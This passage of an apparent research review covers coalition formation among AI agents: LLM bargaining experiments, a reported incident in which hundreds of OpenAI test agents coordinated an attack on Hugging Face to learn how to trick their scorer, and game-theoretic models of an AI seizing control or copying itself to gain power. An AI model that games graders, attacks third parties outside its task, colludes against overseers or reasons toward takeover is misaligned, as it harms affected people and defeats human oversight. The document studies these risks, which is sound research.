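In *Coalition Formation in LLM Agent Networks* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026), agents chose partners for a task with no opponent. Two agents ran on GPT-4, two on Claude 3 Opus and two on Llama 3, all models from 2024. The agents answered questions that required mathematics, factual knowledge and logic, and each model was slightly better than the others at one of these. One agent at a time could move to another group or work alone. Each episode ended when no agent chose to move, or after 30 rounds.

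Guo and colleagues call an arrangement Nash-stable if no agent would rather move while the others stay where they are. Unlike the core, this definition does not consider whether several agents would leave together. It also lets an agent join a group without anyone's permission, so the experiment cannot show whether strong agents would shut out weak ones.

Each condition had 400 episodes. When the prompt asked agents only for their preference, 41.8% of episodes ended in a stable arrangement. The rate was 58.4% when agents reasoned step by step, and 73.2% when the prompt also led them through each group's skills, gaps and coordination costs. With random grouping, it was 28.3%.

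Mixing models made little difference to stability. With the most detailed prompt, the stability rate was 81.2% for groups of Claude agents, 78.5% for GPT-4 and 62.3% for Llama. These average 74%, almost the same as the 73.2% for the mixed set.

However, these results do not fit the published payoffs. A group's value is its best member's score in each skill, averaged over the three skills, minus a coordination cost of

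0.15 × k^1.3,

where k is the number of members. The members share this value equally. An agent working alone gets between 0.51 and 0.57. Even a pair that combined the highest scores of all six agents would have a value of only 0.76 − 0.37 = 0.39, or about 0.20 each, and larger groups do worse. Every agent therefore earns more alone than in any group, and the only stable arrangement is for all six to work alone.

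In one episode that Guo and colleagues classify as stable, a GPT-4 agent stopped working alone and joined a pair, reasoning that its skills complemented theirs. By the formula, its payoff fell from 0.57 to 0.04. A simple rule that moves each agent to whichever group gives it the highest payoff should always end with everyone working alone, but the reported success rate for such a rule is only 52.1%.

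Part of the explanation may be that Guo and colleagues tested stability by asking the agents whether they wanted to move, so an agent that consistently prefers a bad group counts as settled. They conclude that stability depends more on consistent preferences than on good ones. Unless the agents faced different payoffs from the published ones, the experiment shows that better prompts make these older models more consistent, but not that the models find coalitions that benefit them.

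### Coalitions over a shared computer

Newer models have formed coalitions without any instruction to do so. In *SCARCE*, Kumar, Abebe and colleagues (2026) gave five coding agents separate programming tasks but only one computer to run code on. Each agent worked on up to four tasks in a row, with 25 minutes and 1,000 credits per task. Time spent queuing for the computer counted against the 25 minutes, so a late place in the queue could leave an agent too little time to finish.

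Before each session on the computer, an agent declared which place in the queue it wanted, for how long, and how many credits it would pay. The agents could then send one another private messages before voting on the order. They were prompted to treat bids as the main criterion.

Kumar and colleagues used a language model to propose categories of behaviour, then revised these by hand into a list of 21. Three language models then judged which categories appeared in each round of negotiation. A coalition counted only if agents explicitly agreed on an arrangement that would outlast the round. Loyalty meant giving up a better option to honour such an arrangement, and exclusion meant favouring a partner over another agent with a similar claim. The table shows the share of rounds with each behaviour during the first task.

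| Model | Coalition formed | Loyalty kept | Agent excluded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 14% | 11% | 2% |
| Kimi K3 | 10% | 1% | 3% |
| GLM-5.3 | 27% | 6% | 0% |
| GLM-5.2 | 16% | 9% | 6% |

The judges found none of these behaviours in the other four models, which were older or smaller (Kimi K2.6, GPT-5.6 Luna, Claude Haiku 4.5 and gpt-oss-120b). Extra reasoning did not change this for GPT-5.6 Luna, which used a wider range of arguments but still formed no coalitions.

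Many of the deals were modest. For example, when two GLM-5.3 agents kept making identical bids, one let the other go first in return for priority at their next tie, and the other kept its promise a round later. Such a deal matters only when bids are equal, so it takes little from anyone else. But Kumar and colleagues note that a standing agreement to take turns resembles bid rotation, a form of collusion in which bidders agree on who will win each auction.

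Agents sometimes helped others without making a deal. In one round, a GLM-5.2 agent with the highest bid gave first place to an agent that would otherwise have run out of time. This did the higher bidder little harm, because it could still finish its own session with 163 seconds to spare.

None of the 21 categories covers broken promises, so we cannot compare rates of loyalty and betrayal. The closest evidence is that coalitions and exchanges of favours became less common later in a run, as agents turned to bidding wars. Among GLM-5.3 agents, the median winning bid rose from 350 credits in the first quarter of the run to 625 in the last. But an agent can abandon an alliance for a bidding war without breaking any specific promise.

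The design may have contributed to this decline. After each task, agents wrote a report on their mistakes, which encouraged them to drop strategies that had not completed the task. The tasks were so hard that no agent completed one in the first round, so even a useful alliance would have looked like a failure. Kumar and colleagues have not yet established whether the coalitions helped or harmed the group's work.

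Memory had a clearer effect. When GLM-5.3 agents could not remember earlier rounds, the share of rounds with a coalition fell from 27% to zero, and loyalty and exchanges of favours disappeared too. The theory of repeated games would predict this, since agents have little reason to do favours that nobody will remember. Developers could therefore prevent some coalitions by limiting what agents remember, but this would make the agents worse at long tasks.

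In another version, one agent started with 1,500 credits and the others with 1,000. A rich GLM-5.3 agent won first place in 45% of rounds while it still had most of its money, but only 11% once it had less than a third left. A rich GPT-5.6 Luna agent managed its money better and won 73% of rounds overall, compared with the 20% that each of five equal agents could expect. How long an advantage in resources lasts can therefore depend on the model that has it.

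Coalition theory suggests that poorer agents will unite against a richer one. Kumar and colleagues found no statistically significant pattern in how strategies changed between equal and unequal starting conditions. However, the rich agent had only 1.5 times as much as each rival, and any two rivals together had more than it did.

The experiment resembles sharing a data centre more closely than Diplomacy does, because the agents compete for a resource they need for other work. But it tests each model separately and leaves mixed groups to future work. If only advanced models form coalitions, people with cheaper agents could lose access to shared resources as well as getting worse prices. Kumar and colleagues raise this possibility and could test it by putting both kinds of model in the same queue.

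### Hundreds of agents with a common aim

The largest recorded case of AI agents acting as a group arose in July 2026, while OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of tens of thousands of agents that it meant to keep isolated from one another. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated with a researcher from Redwood Research. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 of the agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files over several days. About 700 went on to take part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

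No one had told these agents to form a group. Many had tasks that were impossible to complete honestly, and they wanted to trick the automated scorer into passing their work. They joined the attack mainly to learn how the scorer worked. Of the 533 agents that had been exchanging messages for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% soon took part. They recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their task, but they thought it would help the group and were generally inclined to help their peers.

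The group developed a division of labour. One agent issued about 10% of all assignments while it was active, and agents that received work from it often passed some on. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had received work that originated with this coordinator. The agents also adopted words such as "HOLD" and "VETO" to avoid interfering with one another. These conventions did not always work, and the agents sometimes came into conflict.

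Some agents risked failing their own tasks to run experiments for the others. Suppose such an experiment ends the volunteer's run but raises the chance of passing by 0.1 percentage points for each of 700 other agents. Together, they gain 0.7 expected passes. A volunteer that cares only about its own score gains nothing, so it should refuse if it has any chance of passing.

The volunteers may have cared about the others or had little to lose, and METR's evidence supports both explanations. The agents often said they wanted to help, but the coordinator also appointed recruiters that looked for agents with little budget left and sometimes put considerable pressure on them. One recruiter told an agent that it would lose nothing because the scorer would fail it anyway. The sacrifices are therefore weaker evidence of loyalty than they first appear.

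METR thinks the group reached some milestones that even a long-running agent of similar ability probably could not have reached alone. But the group never found a general way to trick the scorer during the period METR studied, and METR could not determine how much of the coordination helped and how much was a distraction. The investigators spent six days at OpenAI and had about 1,300 transcripts. They had to analyse most of these with AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. The broad account of mass participation is much more reliable than any precise percentage.

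The incident supports one premise of the argument that AIs could ally against humans, which is that large numbers of them can organise quickly without people arranging it. It is much weaker evidence about alliances between AIs with different goals, because most of the agents ran on the same internal OpenAI model. Redwood researcher Greenblatt (2026) estimates in a summary that GPT-5.6 Sol, the other model he names, accounted for about 5% of the activity.

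The agents had different tasks, but a general way to trick the scorer would have helped all of them, and one agent's success would not have reduced another's chance. They therefore had no prize to divide and little reason to expel anyone. If the scorer could have passed only ten agents, each would have had a reason to keep its discoveries secret. Agents with shared goals may still report misconduct. Kumar and colleagues cite a case study of AI research agents in which cheating spread through the group, but some agents began to audit and report the others without being told to.

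## Which conditions existing models combine and which they leave out

The table compares the main models and experiments in which the parties want different things, unlike in the OpenAI incident. "Yes" means the researchers built the condition into their model, proposal or experiment. Unequal resources include unequal strength in a fight and unequal fallbacks. A stronger language model counts as having more computation, though it may differ in other ways. Conflict means agents can seize or destroy what others have. The last five rows are experiments.

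| | Parties | Different goals | Unequal resources | Unequal computation | Conflict | Binding commitments | Humans in coalitions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goldstein | 2 | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No | No |
| Salib and Goldstein | 2 | Yes | No | No | Yes | Partly | No |
| Mohseni | 2 | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Partly | No |
| Gilboa and Samet | 2 | Yes | No | Yes | Partly | No | No |
| Larson and Sandholm | 2 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No |
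| Duclaux and colleagues | 2 | Yes | No | Partly | No | Yes | No |
| DiGiovanni | 2 | Yes | No | Partly | Yes | Yes | No |
| Neyman's two allies | 3 | Yes | No | Yes | No | Partly | No |
| Sandholm and Lesser | Any | Yes | Yes | Partly | No | Yes | No |
| Acemoglu and colleagues | Any | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No | No |
| Heitzig | Any | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes | No |
| Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein | 2 or more | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No | No |
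| Collina and colleagues | 2 or more | Yes | No | No | No | Yes | No |
| Redwood Research | 3 | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Partly | Yes |
| Liang and Xu | 2 | Yes | No | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Anthropic's market | 69 | Yes | No | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Guo and colleagues | 6 | Yes | No | Partly | No | No | No |
| Kumar and colleagues | 5 | Yes | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| Wongkamjan and colleagues | 7 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |

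Fifteen of the 19 rows have two or three full entries, one of which is always for different goals. No theoretical model in the table lets three or more agents with unequal computing power both choose their allies and fight. Sandholm and Lesser come close on computation, but agents in their model cannot attack each other. Redwood's early AI can side with humans or with a later AI, but Redwood describes this choice informally and does not model how well each party reasons.

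The Diplomacy games that Wongkamjan and colleagues ran combine the most conditions. They lack only binding commitments, but the rules set every player's goals.

### What research agendas ask for

In the *Economic Theory and Game Theory* part of its Alignment Project research agenda, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) asks how to model "more capable" or "more intelligent". The question matters for scalable oversight, in which a series of AIs would align and monitor increasingly capable ones. AISI suggests studying cases where both the overseer and the AI have limited computing power but the overseer has much less. It also asks whether other ways of modelling limited reasoning would lead to different equilibria.

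Modelers must also choose which equilibria to look for. Game theorists often require an equilibrium to be subgame perfect, which means that no player relies on a threat they would not want to carry out when the time came. AISI points out that this requirement may be too narrow for AIs that can credibly commit themselves. In Chicken, for example, it would rule out an AI's threat to fight at any cost, but an AI that had rewritten itself to commit to that threat might carry it out.

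AISI's agenda covers collusion, including between an AI and the system that monitors it, but it does not mention coalition theory. Conitzer and Oesterheld explicitly leave it out, saying in a footnote that their programme is mainly about non-cooperative game theory, though the theory of coalitions "may yet play a role".

In one of Conitzer and Oesterheld's examples, two AIs jointly provide a service that is only as good as the worse of their two contributions. Each AI's payoff is the quality of the service, plus a bonus of 4 if its own contribution is the worse one, or 2 if they are equal. If both choose quality 7, each gets 9. But either could drop to 6 and get 10, and the other would then undercut it. The only equilibrium is quality 0, with a payoff of 2 for each, even though both AIs care almost entirely about quality. A coalition theorist would assume that they could sign an agreement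 to provide quality 7, which would solve the problem. Conitzer and Oesterheld want to explain how AIs could reach such an outcome without assuming that someone enforces it.

For a broader list of problems, AISI refers readers to *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), a taxonomy by Lewis Hammond and colleagues that discusses risks including collusion and unequal information. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) calls for more game-theoretic research on AIs that cooperate with one another. It also calls for such research on a case close to the missing combination, in which AIs have conflicting goals and some side with humans while others try to disempower them.

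Few people work on these questions. Shallow Review's *Theory for aligning multiple AIs* estimates that the field has the equivalent of about ten full-time researchers. It lists 11 recent outputs, and none of their titles mentions coalitions.

### Whether other work fills the gap

Several recent papers add one of the missing conditions to a theory of coalitions. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) studies language models that choose coalitions by looking a limited number of steps ahead. It gives a lower bound on the probability that no single agent will choose to leave its coalition. With 16 agents, a 1% chance of error for each, and a 5% chance that the limited look-ahead misses something important, the bound is 1 − 0.16 − 0.05, or 79%. But the paper leaves out groups that leave together, such as two agents allied against a third, because stability against them is harder to enforce.

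*Dynamic Coalition Formation and Communication Pricing in Skill-Based Agentic AI Systems* (2026) gives agents different skills. It leaves open whether any division of the gains is stable, except in a trivial case where the agents' skills do not overlap and they gain nothing by working together. In *Formation of international environmental agreements and payoff allocation* (2026), countries plan a fixed number of steps ahead and join a sequence of coalitions only if that sequence eventually gives them at least what they could get alone.

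The clearest case of unequal foresight is in *Matching with Myopic and Farsighted Players* (Herings, Mauleon and Vannetelbosch, 2017), which studies marriage markets where only some people foresee how others will react. If all the women are far-sighted, the stable matching that is best for women is a stable outcome by itself.

A small example shows how foresight can help agents get the partners they want. Suppose two far-sighted agents, F and G, need partners from a short-sighted pair, s and t. F prefers t and G prefers s, but s prefers F and t prefers G. F starts with s and G with t, which suits the short-sighted agents. F and G then both leave their partners. Now s and t are alone and will accept anyone, so F takes t and G takes s. This example combines unequal look-ahead with a choice of partners, and it suggests that planning ability can bring better terms even without force. However,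 it covers only pairs, and no agent can gain by attacking or excluding a third party.

*An Entropy-based Framework for Hybrid Coalitions in Game Theory. Part I* (Sepúlveda-Fontaine and Amigó, 2026) models a coalition of one human and one AI. Each proposes an action, and a rule based on how much their past choices differ determines whose proposal they carry out. The two are partners from the start, so the model cannot show why they joined or whether either would do better elsewhere. Coalitions do form in *AI-Generated Compromises for Coalition Formation* (2025), but through a mediator that proposes compromises for the members to vote on.

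*Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (Saklakov, 2026) models conflict, but only between one AI and one human authority. The AI receives a reward of 1 per period until humans shut it down, and it can accept a one-time loss to seize control and remove that risk. If it discounts future rewards by 1% per period and faces a 1% chance of shutdown each period, cooperation is worth about 50 and a takeover is worth 99 minus the loss. The AI therefore does better by taking over if the loss is less than about 49.

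Saklakov concludes that no peaceful equilibrium exists unless the AI would lose by seizing control. But he keeps the risk of shutdown at 1% in his calculation even when humans choose to trust the AI. If humans who trusted the AI never shut it down, cooperation would be worth 100 and no takeover would be worth more. He also conjectures that a single AI with a reason to seize power could destabilise a world of several AIs. He leaves the proof to future work and suggests coalition theory as one possible tool.

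None of these works combines coalitions of three or more agents, different goals, unequal computation and conflict. The search may have missed a model that does, but the conditions left out match those that Saklakov and *The Deterministic Horizon* set aside.

### Why the conditions are hard to combine

A group of n agents can form 2ⁿ − 1 coalitions, which is 7 for three agents, 1,023 for ten, and more than 10¹⁵ for fifty. *From Necklaces to Coalitions* (2026) studies how the agents could share the work of calculating each coalition's value. Each coalition has a single value if that value depends only on its members. If outsiders can attack, the value also depends on how the outsiders group themselves, and the number of values rises to 10 for three agents and 562,595 for ten.

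Real agents could not work through all of these. *On the Complexity of Core, Kernel, and Bargaining Set* (2008) cites an argument that theorists should judge a solution concept partly by how much computation it requires, since realistic agents cannot reason without limit. *Cooperative oligopoly games with boundedly rational firms* (Lekeas and Stamatopoulos, 2012) lets firms guess how their rivals will group instead of working it out, and finds that a stable division exists if there are enough firms. The size of the problem makes a general theory difficult, but the case of three parties needs only ten values, so there must be another reason why nobody has solved it.

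Even with three players, the number of equilibria is a problem. In a repeated game, almost any outcome can be an equilibrium if it gives each player at least what that player could secure against everyone else combined. Adding a third player lowers this minimum because the other two can coordinate, so the theory allows more outcomes and predicts less. In Neyman's example, the minimum fell from 5 to 4.

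Unequal computation is hard to model because a theorist cannot work out the best plan of an AI that reasons better than the theorist. Models avoid this problem by using tasks whose solution we already know, such as counting to round 100. *Game Theory with Costly Computation* (Halpern and Pass, 2008) instead uses a game in which a player sees a large number and wins $2 for correctly saying whether it is prime, loses $1,000 for a wrong answer, or takes $1 for giving up. Suppose a strong AI can compute the answer for $0.10 and a weak one for $1.20. We can predict that the strong AI will compute and keep $1.90, and that the weak one will give up, without knowing whether the number is prime.

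But that works only if we know every option and its payoff. In a negotiation, the strong AI might find an option the theorist never listed. AISI also raises this problem, asking how well safety mechanisms would hold up against actions nobody anticipated.

Finally, AIs can change the number of parties. If three parties with equal bargaining weights split 60 units, each gets 20. If one of them is an AI that copies itself, and the copy counts as a fourth party, each gets 15, so the AI and its copy together hold 30. If two of the original three merge instead, their joint share falls from 40 to 30. The modeller must therefore decide who counts as a party before predicting shares.

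Treating a human and an AI as one player raises a further difficulty. Sepúlveda-Fontaine and Amigó show that if two partners take turns deciding, their joint choices can favour option A over B, B over C, and C over A. No payoff function can describe such cyclic choices, so we cannot model the pair as one player.

### A minimal model with two AIs and humans

The smallest useful model would have a strong AI, a weaker AI and one group of humans. Suppose each can produce nothing alone, any two can produce 10 units, and all three can produce 12. *Cooperative Integer Programming Games* (2026) uses these values to show how an agreement can fail. If any two members may leave together, each pair must get at least 10 units to stay. That requires 15 units in total, but the three can produce only 12.

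A version of the example that includes power could give the strong AI 5 units, humans 4 and the weaker AI 3, and allow the stronger member of any pair to seize everything once the third party is gone. The right to leave would then have value only for a pair whose members can trust each other, and the humans' share would depend on who can make binding promises.

| Who can make binding promises | Pairs willing to leave | What humans can keep of the 12 units |
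|---|---|---|
| Nobody | None | Any share, including an equal 4 |
| Only the two AIs, to each other | The two AIs | At most 2 |
| All three | Every pair | No division is stable |

Computation can change the last row. Suppose the weaker AI and the humans plan badly without the strong AI and can produce only 4 units as a pair. One division is then stable, with 8 units for the strong AI and 2 each for the weaker AI and the humans. The planning advantage makes an agreement possible and gives the strong AI two thirds of the total.

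In the middle row, humans' ability to destroy 3 units after the AIs had left would protect humans only if the AIs anticipated it. The AIs would then expect to get only 7 by leaving, and humans could keep up to 5. *Coalitional stability under myopic expectations and externalities* (Bonifacio, Fonseca-Mairena and Neme, 2025) studies agents who judge a move by its immediate result and expect no reaction. Two such AIs would still demand 10 and leave if they did not get it.

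These results come from simple arithmetic and a particular set of numbers. A proper model would need to derive them from a bargaining process, and its author would have to choose several more assumptions:

- **What computation does.** It could improve joint plans, as in Sandholm and Lesser's theory, or let an agent predict its rivals or look further ahead. These advantages need not go together.
- **Whether the excluded party can bid.** *Cooperative Integer Programming Games* puts the loss from instability at nearly 17%, because a pair forms and produces 10 units instead of 12. But if the two AIs took 5 each, humans could offer one of them 6 and keep 4, so the pair is safe only if humans can't make that offer.
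- **What happens to those who stay.** In Heitzig's model, one departure can end the agreement for everyone. If the others could carry on without the member who left, leaving would be a weaker threat.
- **Whether humans choose when to shut an AI down.** A fixed risk, as in Saklakov's model, leaves out the possibility that humans could offer safety in exchange for cooperation.
- **Whether humans act as one.** Mohseni found that rival groups of humans can undercut each other until they lose what their help is worth, and Saklakov suggests that factions might bid for an AI's loyalty.
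- **Whether an AI can copy itself.** If a copy doubled the strong AI's power from 5 to 10, it could defeat the other two together, who have only 7, and would no longer need an ally.
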